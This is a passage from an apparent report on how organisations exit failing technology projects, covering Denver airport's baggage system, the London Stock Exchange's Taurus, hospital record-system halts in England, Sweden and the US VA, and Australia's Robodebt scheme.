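United tried to use the system for ordinary incoming luggage, but it failed over Christmas 1995. Baggage handlers took over with tugs and carts, in an operation that moved 55,000 bags a day, according to Westword's *The DIA Underground*. During a ten-day test the following February, 40% of incoming bags arrived late and more than 500 never arrived. In March United and BAE sued each other over the final payment of $17.5 million. In its court filings, United called the system an "engineering disaster" that it might have to scrap. But it kept using the outgoing part for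 nine more years, and eventually got it to handle some bags transferring between flights.

United had reasons to wait. The outgoing part of the system worked, though it kept breaking down, and giving it up meant hiring more baggage handlers. A United spokesman said in Computerwoche's *United axes troubled baggage system at Denver airport* that the airline had spent "enormous amounts of money" trying to fix the system. The spending could be a sign of escalation, but the spokesman cited it as a reason for giving up. Keil told the same publication that someone should have shut the system down in 1994.

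By 2005 the machine was ageing and cost about $1 million a month to maintain. BAE no longer existed. United had filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and was looking for savings at every airport, and fuel prices were rising. That summer United tried using handlers for bags on connecting flights. According to The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005), far fewer bags were mishandled that July than in July 2004. Comparing the two months gives only weak evidence, since traffic and weather also vary, but managers saw from the trial that the manual method worked at Denver before they had to rely on it.

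The manual method had also improved. Handlers now used handheld scanners to read each bag's bar code whenever it changed hands, so managers could track luggage through the airport without a central computer moving it. The automated system also no longer saved much labour, because United expected a smaller maintenance crew to offset the extra handlers. United switched the system off on 6 October 2005.

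Even after the shutdown, United's lease obliged it to pay the city $60 million a year for the baggage system until 2025, five times what the shutdown would save in maintenance. This did not make the shutdown a mistake, because United owed the rent whether or not the system ran, so the rent was as irrelevant to the decision as money already spent.

The airline then sought to reduce its rent. The system still carried about $600 million of debt, and in December 2005 the airport tentatively agreed to assume $184 million of United's payments. In return, United promised to bring more connecting passengers through Denver, as Associated Press' *United Airlines, Denver Airport Reach Deal* (2005) reported. AviationPros' *Denver Gate Deal Permits Frontier, United To Grow Presence* (2006) describes a second deal five months later, in which the airport assumed another $110 million and United gave up six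 gates that a competitor wanted. The two deals covered nearly half the remaining debt. The city feared losing United's flights, which gave the airline leverage that a smaller tenant would not have had.

The airport also wrote down the value of the system and so reported a loss of $44.5 million for 2005 instead of a profit of $40.5 million, according to AviationPros' *Despite snowstorms, DIA landed record profit in '06* (2007). Years later, United was still negotiating to pay off the debt on 220,000 square feet of unused baggage space under Concourse B, FlightGlobal reported.

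### What the Denver figures cover

Published figures for the Denver system differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $175.6 million | BAE's contract, dated April 1992 | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| $195.6 million | BAE's final contract, dated May 1992 | GAO |
| About $300 million | Building both the automated and the manual system, up to May 1995 | Gryszkowiec |
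| About $360 million | The delay, from January 1994 to February 1995, for the airport and the airlines | GAO |
| $340 million | Interest during the delay, as an airport spokesman gave it in 2005 | Computerwoche |

The two contract figures are probably compatible, because they differ by exactly $20 million, the value of a preliminary contract BAE signed in December 1991 to start work.

GAO's figure for the delay has four parts: $230 million in operating deficits, $37 million in income the new airport would have earned, $86 million for the manual system and the changes to the automated one, and $8 million in fees for issuing more bonds. The construction figure also includes the $86 million. With that amount counted only once, construction and delay together cost roughly $575 million by the time the airport opened.

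The baggage system did not cause all of that. Gryszkowiec attributed the first two postponements, which moved the opening from October 1993 to March 1994, to unfinished construction and only the later ones to baggage. GAO's chronology, published three months later, lists baggage problems as part of the reason for the first postponement and a main reason for the second. Most of the airport's overrun of close to $2 billion came from other additions, such as larger concourses.

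The interest figures largely overlap with the operating deficit, which already includes bond payments. GAO's *Denver International Airport*, a separate 1995 report on the airport's finances, puts the extra interest at about $300 million, somewhat less than the spokesman remembered ten years later. Accounts of the track's length also vary, from 17 miles (GAO) to 26 miles (The New York Times). GAO's figure comes from an inventory of the original design, which lists another 5.5 miles of conveyor belts separately.

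### Four phases of getting out

In *De-escalating information technology projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) followed the Denver case over time and used their findings to develop a four-phase model of de-escalation, the process by which an organisation reduces its commitment to a failing course of action.

In the first phase, people with the authority to act recognise that there is a problem. This is hard because every large project has setbacks, and managers must decide when these are more than the usual trouble. Officials at Denver acted only after the airlines, the press and federal investigators had put pressure on them, even though tests had already failed.

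In the second phase, managers re-examine the course they have chosen. They find out how serious the problem is and may also redefine it. Webb had been asking how to make the baggage system work, but as the cost of delay mounted, the question became how to open the airport. Tugs and carts were a good way to do that, though they would not fix the baggage system.

Next, managers look for an alternative and persuade others to accept it. Logplan's report mattered at this stage because the city had rejected tugs and carts in favour of something more ambitious, and an outside consultant could recommend them without having to defend that decision.

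In the last phase, managers carry out the exit, which involves preparing the people it affects and protecting reputations. City officials blamed BAE for the failure and described the manual system as a temporary measure that would later back up the automated one. They were less successful at preparing people. Webb tried to impose the manual system on United but had to negotiate when the airline resisted.

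### Taurus

After investors trade shares, someone has to work out who owes what to whom and then transfer the shares and the money, a step known as settlement. The London Stock Exchange had used a computer system called Talisman for the first step since 1979, but settlement still ran on paper. Taurus was meant to replace the paper with electronic records of ownership.

The Exchange began Taurus in 1986, expecting it to take three years and cost £6 million, but set it aside for more urgent work. It revived the project in 1988, after the 1987 stock market crash had exposed the weakness of paper settlement. By autumn 1988 the cost estimate had reached £60 million, and in March 1989 the Exchange dropped the project again.

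The project had resumed by the end of the year. A committee representing brokers, banks and other firms considered 17 designs and chose a complicated compromise that combined features of several. The new budget was £50 million, with a launch planned for October 1991.

Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the Exchange in November 1989, as this version was getting under way. In interviews after the cancellation, he said he had doubts from the start and raised them with the chairman and senior bankers, but was told that Taurus was in good hands. The board had already approved the funding, and a partner from the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand was overseeing the work. Rawlins stopped arguing and concentrated on reorganising the Exchange.

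To save time, the Exchange bought an existing software package and hired its maker, Vista, to adapt it. Its team expected this to cost £1 million and take about a year. In August 1991 the Exchange asked Coopers & Lybrand, which was already overseeing the project, to review it. Coopers concluded that Taurus was still feasible but could not be ready before April 1993. Rawlins considered stopping the project then, but let it continue. By the middle of 1992 the adaptation had cost £14 million, Vista had modified only half the software, and the launch date had slipped repeatedly.

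In autumn 1992 the project manager asked for 18 more consultants. Rawlins refused and commissioned a review from a different firm, Andersen Consulting. Its eight-page report in December described Taurus as "not designed, let alone built" and estimated that finishing and testing it would take three more years. This gave Rawlins the evidence to stop a project that the board, the securities industry and the Bank of England had backed.

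Rawlins expected the board to dismiss the report as a loss of nerve, so he asked a senior partner at Coopers to check the findings. In February 1993 Coopers estimated that the remaining work would take at least 15 months, followed by a year of testing. This made it hard for the board to claim that a rival firm had invented the problem.

Rawlins also had to show that the market could manage without Taurus. Talisman was old but still running, and Rawlins recommended it to the board as "cheap, cheerful, and it bloody well works". Staff began preparing for a simpler settlement system, later named Crest. Before the board met, Rawlins privately warned trusted board members, industry leaders and the Bank of England that the Exchange might have to cancel Taurus. At the meeting, Rawlins told members to forget the money and think about the time, since even another 15 months of work would not guarantee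 that everything would fit together. This was a shrewd way to handle sunk costs, because it gave the board a reason to stop without first agreeing that it had wasted the money.

On 11 March 1993 the Exchange announced the cancellation and Rawlins resigned. According to Rawlins, offering to take the blame was part of the plan, because board members would not cancel the project if they had to answer for it themselves. This account flatters him, and Keil and Montealegre are careful not to vouch for it. He had intended to leave at the end of the year anyway. The Independent later reported that he had received £174,000 in compensation and a 28% pay rise for his final year. The Herald reported that 220 other employees lost their jobs.

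The Exchange had spent more than £80 million on Taurus, and securities firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it. If both figures are right, the Exchange paid about a sixth of the total. Early reports gave lower figures. Tech Monitor put the Exchange's own cost at £75 million, and *City in 275m pounds computer fiasco* (Willcock, 1993) put the overall cost at £275 million. *Riding a Tiger*, a later case study, describes Taurus as a £500 million venture, which is close to the combined spending of the Exchange and the firms.

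Many of those firms had never been keen on it. A comment piece in The Independent said the Exchange's members worried about the cost, some companies had refused to help, and the big investors were indifferent or hostile. But Rawlins remembered that senior figures in the City were terrified of stopping. Both accounts may be true, since few people had been willing to criticise the project in public.

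The Bank of England set up a task force to find a replacement for Taurus and gave it until the end of June to report. Within two days of the cancellation, City firms were proposing a clearing house run by users such as banks instead of by the Exchange (Rodgers, 1993, *Exchange faces reduced role*). The replacement, Crest, opened in 1996, after its network providers had failed a round of tests and fallen behind schedule. By stopping Taurus, the Exchange avoided further spending but lost control of the system that replaced it.

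### How far to trust the model

Keil and Montealegre take the fit between Denver and Taurus as evidence that their model applies to a range of projects. This evidence is weak because they already had the model when they described Taurus, and its phases, which include noticing a problem, reconsidering the project and finding an alternative, are broad enough to cover almost any deliberate exit. They had studied more than 40 cases of escalation in computing projects but described only these two in detail.

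Both cases also ended in an exit, so we can't tell from them which steps led to it. A better test would be projects that went through the same steps and carried on, as Taurus did for a time. By August 1991 it had missed several deadlines, the exchange's chief executive had doubts and an outside firm had reviewed it, yet it continued for another 19 months.

The order of the phases is somewhat flexible. Rawlins decided to cancel after reading Andersen's report and only then looked for an alternative to offer the board. At Denver, Webb did little to prepare United, but the city still got out, though it had to leave part of the system running.

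The history of Taurus supports the emphasis on finding an alternative. When the Exchange dropped the project in March 1989, it had no replacement, and the project returned within months. When it dropped Taurus again in 1993, it could fall back on Talisman while others built Crest, and Taurus did not return.

A rival explanation is that exits depend on who has power. *The Politics of Risk* (Drummond, 1996) argued from the Taurus case that the balance of power between decision makers ultimately determines which risks they accept. This explains why a new chief executive's doubts counted for little in 1989. It also fits Denver, where automation survived on the concourse of an airline that carried more than half the airport's traffic. Drummond also warned that risk analysis can give managers a false sense of control. The 1991 Coopers review may have done this, since it found Taurus feasible and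 the board then approved more money. Outside reviewers, whom Keil and Montealegre recommend hiring, are therefore more useful when they have no stake in the project.

A more serious limitation for deployed systems is that the model is based on two decisions managers made before launch. United's exit in 2005 is a better test. By 1996 United had recognised the problem and told a court about it, and tugs and carts were already moving most of the airport's luggage. Much of the model's first and third phases was therefore complete nine years before the system was switched off. The main changes after that were financial, as maintenance costs rose and United went bankrupt. The model is useful for listing what an exit plan must cover, but it is little help in predicting when the exit will happen.

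It also assumes that managers have time. The Canadian government has spent years looking for an alternative to Phoenix, and Rawlins had about three months between Andersen's report and the board meeting. When faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital began placing unwanted orders in 2012, the firm had less than an hour.

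## What happened when health-record programmes were halted?

A hospital that abandons a records system usually has more time than Knight Capital had, but it must keep treating patients while it switches. Health services in three countries have faced this constraint. England's government declared its National Programme for IT dismantled in 2011. The Swedish region of Västra Götaland stopped using a new system three days after its launch in November 2024, and another region, Skåne, later moved to drop the same product without having launched it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, paused the rollout of its new records system in 2023 and resumed it in 2026.

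All of them bought Millennium, a records system from the American company Cerner, which Oracle took over in 2022. In England, Millennium went to hospitals in London and the South, while the rest of the country was due to get a different product, Lorenzo. The product alone therefore can't explain why the outcomes differed so much, although each customer had its own version.

| Programme | What stopped | Who decided | Position under the contract | What clinicians used afterwards |
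|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2011 | Central management of the programme | National government | Supplier contracts continued | Whatever their hospital already had |
| Västra Götaland, 2024 | Millennium, three days after launch | Regional director, then the elected council | Temporary agreement with Oracle during the pause | The old systems |
| Skåne, 2026 | Preparations for a launch | Officials, in a proposal to the regional board | Supplier had guaranteed safety certification by launch | The old systems |
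| US veterans' hospitals, 2023 | Most new installations | The VA | Renegotiated into one-year terms | Millennium where it was installed, old systems elsewhere |

### England: an ending in name

The National Programme for IT began in 2002, mainly to give every patient in England a detailed electronic record that family doctors, hospitals and community services could share. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with four companies and expected to finish by 2010.

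Accenture, the first supplier to leave, set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its regions to Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which then covered the whole of the North, Midlands and East. Fujitsu, which supplied the South, disagreed with the department over a list of changes. The department thought most of them were repairs needed to make Fujitsu's system fit for use, but Fujitsu considered them all new requests and wanted extra money. Talks failed, and the department terminated the contract in 2008.

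After Fujitsu left, clinicians in the South kept using the system at the seven hospital trusts (the local bodies that run NHS hospitals) that already had it. BT, the supplier for London, took over those trusts' data and support. No other acute hospital trust in the region received a system in the next three years. BT's new contract paid it £454 million to supply 35 of the 90 organisations that Fujitsu had been due to serve. Three of the hospital installations cost about 47% more than the same system in London, though BT said it was delivering them differently.

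Fujitsu had received £151 million of a contract originally worth £896 million, according to Computer Weekly's *NPfIT legacy*. Sir David Nicholson, chief executive of the NHS in England, told MPs in 2013 that the advice at the time of the termination was that "everything would be fine". By 2013 the dispute was in arbitration and each side wanted compensation from the other. The Law Gazette put the legal costs of leaving and renegotiating the programme's contracts at more than £37 million, most of it spent on the Fujitsu case.

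The department had given up on its original plan well before ministers announced the programme's end. From 2009 it let hospital trusts build on the systems they already had. By March 2011 suppliers had delivered the new records systems to only about 20 of the 171 acute trusts covered by the original contracts. CSC was so late with Lorenzo that it had put stopgap systems into 81 organisations that could not wait. The contract required CSC to replace these, but the department no longer expected it to replace them all.

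In September 2011 the UK government announced it would dismantle the NHS's National Programme for IT but keep its component parts, each under separate management. Two years later, those parts were "still racking up big costs", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013).

CSC's contracts were the largest of these costs. They were originally worth £3.1 billion, for systems in 220 trusts. CSC had delivered late, which should have put the department in a strong position to renegotiate, but the department had promised CSC 160 trusts in the North and Midlands that would take the system, and it could not provide them. After two years of talks, the department still expected to pay about £2.2 billion. This included £572 million for Lorenzo, or £26 million for each of the 22 trusts assumed to take it. The number of trusts had fallen by nine-tenths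 and the price by less than a third, though these figures are not strictly comparable because the contract also paid for other systems.

Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, objected to spending another half a billion pounds on "hopeless software". But Computer Weekly reported that part of the case for the payments was to avoid another legal dispute like the one with Fujitsu. The cost of ending one contract had thus made the department more reluctant to end another.

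The usual cost figure for the whole programme is £9.8 billion, from the Department of Health's *National Programme for IT* (2013). It leaves out the future cost of Lorenzo and anything the department might owe Fujitsu, although officials presented it as final.

The department estimated that the programme had produced benefits worth £3.7 billion by March 2012, about half of what it had cost by then. These included financial savings, greater efficiency and time saved for patients. The department forecast total benefits of £10.7 billion, £0.9 billion more than the total cost of £9.8 billion. The money still to be spent on Lorenzo would use up most of that margin unless Lorenzo brought further benefits. Two-thirds of the forecast benefits had yet to be achieved, and for three programmes, including the records systems in London and the South, the share was 98%. Local trusts became responsible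 for achieving those benefits from April 2013, which the committee thought made the benefits less likely to appear.

Much of what survived was worth keeping. By 2011 the department had spent about £2 billion on national systems, including a broadband network and a service for sharing X-rays, and most of these worked. Closing them just to complete the dismantling would have harmed hospitals. The records systems also stayed, and the committee expected some of them to remain in use until 2024. Ministers had ended the programme's management structure and its national ambition, but by this report's definitions they had abandoned hardly any deployed systems.

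### Västra Götaland: three days in November

Västra Götaland, the region around Gothenburg, had been working since 2014 to replace much of its hospital software with one shared system. It launched that system, Oracle's Millennium, on 12 November 2024, on a small scale and mainly in its southern area. Konkurrensverket's *Beslut om upphandlingsskadeavgift* (2025), a ruling by the Swedish competition authority, describes the preparations. The region planned to provide less care during the changeover. Local command centres were to deal with problems and pass the hardest ones to a central team in direct contact with Oracle.

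Problems arose in many areas at once, and their combined effect surprised the region. Basic functions failed, and staff in some departments resorted to pen and paper, according to heise online's *Scrapping the millennium*. One doctor told a newspaper that the system was a "hamster wheel of hell". On 15 November the regional director stopped the rollout because the region could not guarantee patients' safety, and staff went back to the old systems.

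The rollback was possible because the old systems still worked and staff still knew how to use them. Most of the region had never switched. Where staff had switched, they had only three days of new entries to reconcile with the old records, which was manageable. A year later, they would have had to reconcile every prescription, referral and test result since the launch.

The region's board ordered an outside review within days. The accounting firm KPMG carried it out and concluded that the organisation was poorly prepared and lacked leadership. The region's own auditors had also examined the project in 2023 and 2024 and made seven recommendations, which Gabrielsson Fredrikson and Iveroth Persson (2026) list in *Regionstyrelsen*. Among other things, the auditors had asked the board to analyse risks to patients more thoroughly, clarify who had the authority to take decisions, and follow the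 project systematically. These recommendations closely match the weaknesses KPMG found, but the list does not date each one, so some may have come too late to prevent the failed launch.

Warnings had also come from abroad. In 2021 several Finnish health districts halted plans to introduce Millennium after hundreds of doctors complained that Cerner had designed it for American conditions.

The region had hired KPMG without inviting other bids, and argued that an unforeseeable emergency had left no time for a tender. The competition authority rejected this and fined the region SEK 400,000. The region had started small and set up command centres, which made it easier to stop. The authority reasoned that a region which takes these precautions must have known that it might have to pause, and might then need a review.

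The project remained paused for the next fifteen months. Västra Götalandsregionen's news page, *Aktuellt*, reports a temporary agreement with Oracle that let both sides adjust their staffing during the pause. Meanwhile, a court upheld the region's right to require contracted private clinics to use Millennium in future, although the region's own hospitals had stopped using it.

In December 2025 the regional board voted unanimously to abandon the idea of a single core system. The elected council agreed on 17 February 2026 and adopted what Västra Götalandsregionen (2026) describes as a modular strategy. The auditors then struck out their seven recommendations because the project they applied to had ended.

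The region wrote off SEK 1,326 million, roughly €120 million, in its accounts for 2025. The loss left the board with negative equity, and the board asked the council to excuse it from making up the difference. The write-off recorded earlier spending that would no longer produce anything, and covered only the part the region still counted as an asset. heise online put the total cost of the project at about €500 million when it reported KPMG's findings.

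### Skåne: testing the product before launch

Region Skåne, in southern Sweden, chose Millennium in 2017 and planned to start using it in March 2025. After the failure in Västra Götaland, twenty doctors in Skåne published an open letter calling on the region to scrap the plan. The region postponed the launch, and in February 2026 the regional director asked the head of the programme whether and when Skåne could get a safe and usable system under its existing contract.

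Region Skåne's *SDV*, presented in March 2026, describes how officials assessed the system. They divided it into 221 areas of hospital work and 395 technical areas. A function counted as fit for purpose if staff could do the task with it and nine out of ten users were likely to do it correctly. It counted as efficient if the task took a reasonable time compared with the existing software. Officials also considered patient safety, compliance with the law and the experience of the public.

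They concluded that the current generation of Millennium could not become efficient enough. They were less sure whether it could be made fit for purpose, or how long that would take. Some functions were unfinished and due by October 2026, and work on others, such as cancer care, had not begun.

These results help show whether the launch or the product was at fault in Västra Götaland. KPMG had mostly blamed poor preparation, which implies that a better-run launch might have succeeded, while many doctors blamed the product. Skåne's officials assumed that every user was trained and had worked with the system for four to six months, so a chaotic first week can't explain their findings. That favours the doctors' view, at least for efficiency. The evidence is limited because the officials were predicting the system's performance rather than observing it in daily use, and because Skåne had its own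 version.

Safety certification was another problem. Cerner had guaranteed in its contract with Skåne that by the time Millennium went into use, it would carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements. Millennium had the mark when Västra Götaland launched it, but the Swedish medicines regulator found that the certificate was for the wrong risk class. A supplementary agreement with Skåne gave the supplier until October 2026 to obtain the right one.

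Officials then compared seven options, including keeping the present systems and developing a new one in-house. In Region Skåne's *Återrapportering av uppdrag* (2026), dated 21 April, they recommended ending the rollout of the current Millennium and studying three alternatives further: a set of linked modules, a single new core system from any supplier, and Oracle's next generation of software. The proposal went to the regional board for its meeting on 29 April. Officials warned that they had done the comparison in very little time and that their judgements were uncertain.

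Keeping Oracle's next product on the list might look like escalation of commitment, or it could be a sensible way to avoid a legal fight while the region works out what it can recover. Officials expected legal and financial consequences from stopping, and a lawyer's review of the 2017 purchase had found no irregularities that might have let the region withdraw easily.

### What the Swedish government's agency found

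In May 2026 the Swedish government asked its eHealth agency to study the market for health-record systems (Regeringskansliet, *Regionernas upphandlingar av journalsystem har kartlagts och analyserats*, 2026). In November the agency reported three reasons why the regions keep running into trouble (quoted in Ewald, *En haltande utredning*, 2026). New suppliers find it hard to enter the market, so few suppliers compete for each contract. Buyers struggle to write contracts that ensure the system will meet their hospitals' needs. High switching costs also make regions more dependent on their current supplier.

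Fia Ewald, a Swedish consultant, thinks that by treating the failures as a problem with the market, the government diverted attention from whether the regions were competent buyers. Ewald points out that health services have also lost large sums on systems they built themselves, where no outside supplier was to blame. Ewald also cites the Church of Sweden, where new payroll and staff-scheduling software caused so much trouble that some parishes left the joint rollout and the church's board apologised. Payroll is much simpler than hospital care, and organisations have run it on computers for decades.

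The criticism is fair, but the agency's point about switching costs still helps explain the two Swedish exits. Västra Götaland could leave Millennium cheaply because it had barely started using it. Both regions still depend on the suppliers of the ageing systems they were trying to replace, and will face the same few bidders when they try again.

### The US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) signed a ten-year contract with Cerner in 2018, worth up to $9.99 billion, to replace software that was in some cases forty years old. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA site to use Cerner's Millennium software in October 2020. *VA moves forward with $330M Oracle EHR rollout*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that dozens of safety concerns emerged there and that senators heard about 60 flaws at a hearing in 2022. The VA still added four more sites that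 year. In April 2023 it paused most further installations until it had dealt with the problems.

The pause protected patients at hospitals that had not yet switched to Millennium, but it did not directly help those at the five that had. Spokane, Walla Walla, Columbus, Roseburg and White City kept using it, and a sixth site, in North Chicago, joined them in 2024. According to heise online, an investigation published that September counted 826 major performance incidents over three and a half years, about 20 a month. Staff at these sites had to work with the faulty system while Oracle and the department repaired it, and employees told investigators of stress and burnout.

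By the time of the pause, Spokane had been using Millennium for two and a half years. Returning to the old software would have meant retraining the staff and converting all the records made in Millennium, for a single hospital that would then be the only one with converted files. The department may have judged that repairing Millennium was safer. But it had made going back harder by adding four sites in 2022, after the first warnings from Spokane.

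The pause improved the department's position with Oracle. In May 2023 the two sides split the remaining five years of the contract into five one-year terms. The department could then decide each year whether to continue, and it used the renewals to bargain. *VA extends Oracle Health EHR contract*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes terms that made both sides accountable for reducing outages, responding to clinicians' complaints and exchanging records with other hospitals.

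Installations resumed in April 2026 at four sites in Michigan. Before the restart, the VA still had serious problems to solve with the pharmacy software and referral routing. In the following months, the trade news site TTA (2026) reported that the new rollout seemed to be going smoothly, apart from difficulties transferring records between veterans' and military hospitals. Three more hospitals, in Indiana, switched in August. The department's leaders say hospital directors are now impatient to get the system. This is not much evidence that the repairs worked, because it covers only a few months at a few sites and comes mainly from the people in charge. Faults in the first installations also took time to appear.

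In August 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs extended its health-record contract with Oracle to May 2031 and raised the contract's ceiling by $17 billion, to $26.94 billion. The department blamed "unanticipated complexities" and expected to reach the original ceiling by the end of the year, according to Washington Technology's *VA boosts EHR modernization contract with Oracle by $17B* (2026).

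By then the department planned to have 19 of its 164 medical facilities on the new system. The first $10 billion would therefore have covered 12% of the sites, at about $525 million each. The new money comes to about $117 million for each of the other 145. Later sites should be cheaper, because the early spending also paid for developing and repairing the software. But they would have to cost less than a quarter as much on average, and the new money must also support the hospitals that already use the system. The department may spend less than the new ceiling allows, but it has already reached one ceiling sooner than it expected.

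### How the three kinds of halt differ

Västra Götaland separated the emergency stop from the permanent decision. One official could order the stop within days because it committed the region to nothing. The permanent decision cost much more and could wait for reviews, a unanimous board and a council vote. The region could separate the two because it had a working fallback. Without one, the regional director would have had to choose between unsafe software and no software, much as the Canadian government had to with Phoenix.

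Because the VA stopped its rollout partway, it has to support both Millennium and its old software until it either finishes the switch or reverses it, and this gets harder to sustain over time. In 2023 fewer than one in thirty of its facilities used Millennium, so going back was still conceivable, but every new site makes it less so. The annual renewals give the department a legal right to leave, but that right is less useful without a replacement, and TTA's main argument for the extension was that no other company was ready to take over.

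England's approach avoided the disruption of switching anything off and spared ministers from defending a single failing programme, but it made the remaining spending harder to track. Once the parts had separate managers, the Public Accounts Committee had to ask the department for yearly updates on costs and benefits that a single programme would have reported routinely.

The quick exit may not be the best outcome for patients in the long run. Västra Götaland has spent more than a decade trying to replace its old systems and still has them. If the VA's repairs hold, its hospitals could have a modern shared record by 2031, and the pause will look like the better choice. Stopping early helped by keeping more options open while nobody could be sure whether the system would improve.

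Clinicians had influence in all three countries because they noticed faults as soon as they tried to use the software, and managers could not run a hospital without them. Staff protests helped end the Swedish launch within days, and in England the department struggled to persuade hospital trusts to take systems it had bought for them. People whose benefits depend on an algorithm rarely have that kind of influence, and they may not know that a computer made the decision.

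## What made governments withdraw welfare algorithms?

Governments in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands took years to withdraw algorithms that harmed people on benefits, and usually did so only after a court case.

Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and two Dutch systems looked for fraud or overpayments. Governments could stop using these systems without interrupting anyone's benefits, so they did not depend on them in the way that kept Phoenix running. Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to set how much care disabled people received, so those states needed another method before they could stop using them.

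### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's federal government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits overpaid to people who had under-reported their earnings. The law based benefits on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services used people's yearly earnings to check the income they had reported each fortnight. The department's software divided a person's yearly earnings by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not prove their actual earnings, the department treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

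Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. They then lose their job, correctly report no earnings and receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the rest of the year. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
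| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$0 | A$150 |

Averaging makes it look as if the person was overpaid A$350 in each of the last 13 fortnights, so the department would have demanded A$4,550 from someone who owed nothing. Someone who had earned A$800 every fortnight and hidden it would have owed the same amount, and the department could not tell from the yearly total which of the two it was dealing with.

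Income averaging was especially unreliable for people on benefits, many of whom do casual or seasonal work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it also misjudged students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. Someone who graduates in December and starts a job in January is both a student and an employee in the same tax year.

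Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting evidence, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

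### Warnings from 2014 to 2017

The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A document sent to ministers the following February said that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging, and it said that the plan required no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

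After heavy public criticism, the Department of Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. These dealt with people's experience of the process but left the real fault, averaging, in place.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, was investigating at the same time. Officials misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 legal advice. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the government then used the report to defend the scheme.

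People were winning challenges to their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, counted about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017 that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court, where a ruling could have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who received the same demand had little chance of learning that others had won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended publishing important first-level decisions.

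Staff continued to object. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at the Department of Human Services, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’*, 2023). *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) says the legal team at Social Services sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging.

Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, responded to critics through the press. The Royal Commission found that his use of information about benefit recipients in the media had discouraged criticism, and called this an abuse of power. It also concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017. Robodebt ran for more than two years after that, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court ruling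 that approved the latest settlement.

### The halt, and a bill that kept growing

Two test cases finally put the question before a court. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sue in early 2019. The department then reduced her debt to zero, which left her with much less to sue over. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had seized.

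In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging was unlawful. In November, five years after the first internal warning, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. On 27 November it agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

By then, Murphy records, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The average claim was roughly A$4,000, too little to justify hiring a lawyer for a federal case. Gordon Legal, a Melbourne law firm, brought a class action without charging its clients and agreed to cover the government's costs if the case failed. Its own reasonable costs came to A$8.4 million. Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case without a firm willing to take that risk.

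In 2020 the government promised to refund the money but continued to fight the class action. It admitted that averages did not establish a debt, but argued that some people had been overpaid and that it could keep what it had collected from them. It also denied owing recipients a duty of care. The two sides settled for A$112 million on the first day of the trial. More than half of the people paid got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

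When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. A commercial litigation funder now helped pay for the case.

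The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Rowland described it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The individual payments should start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

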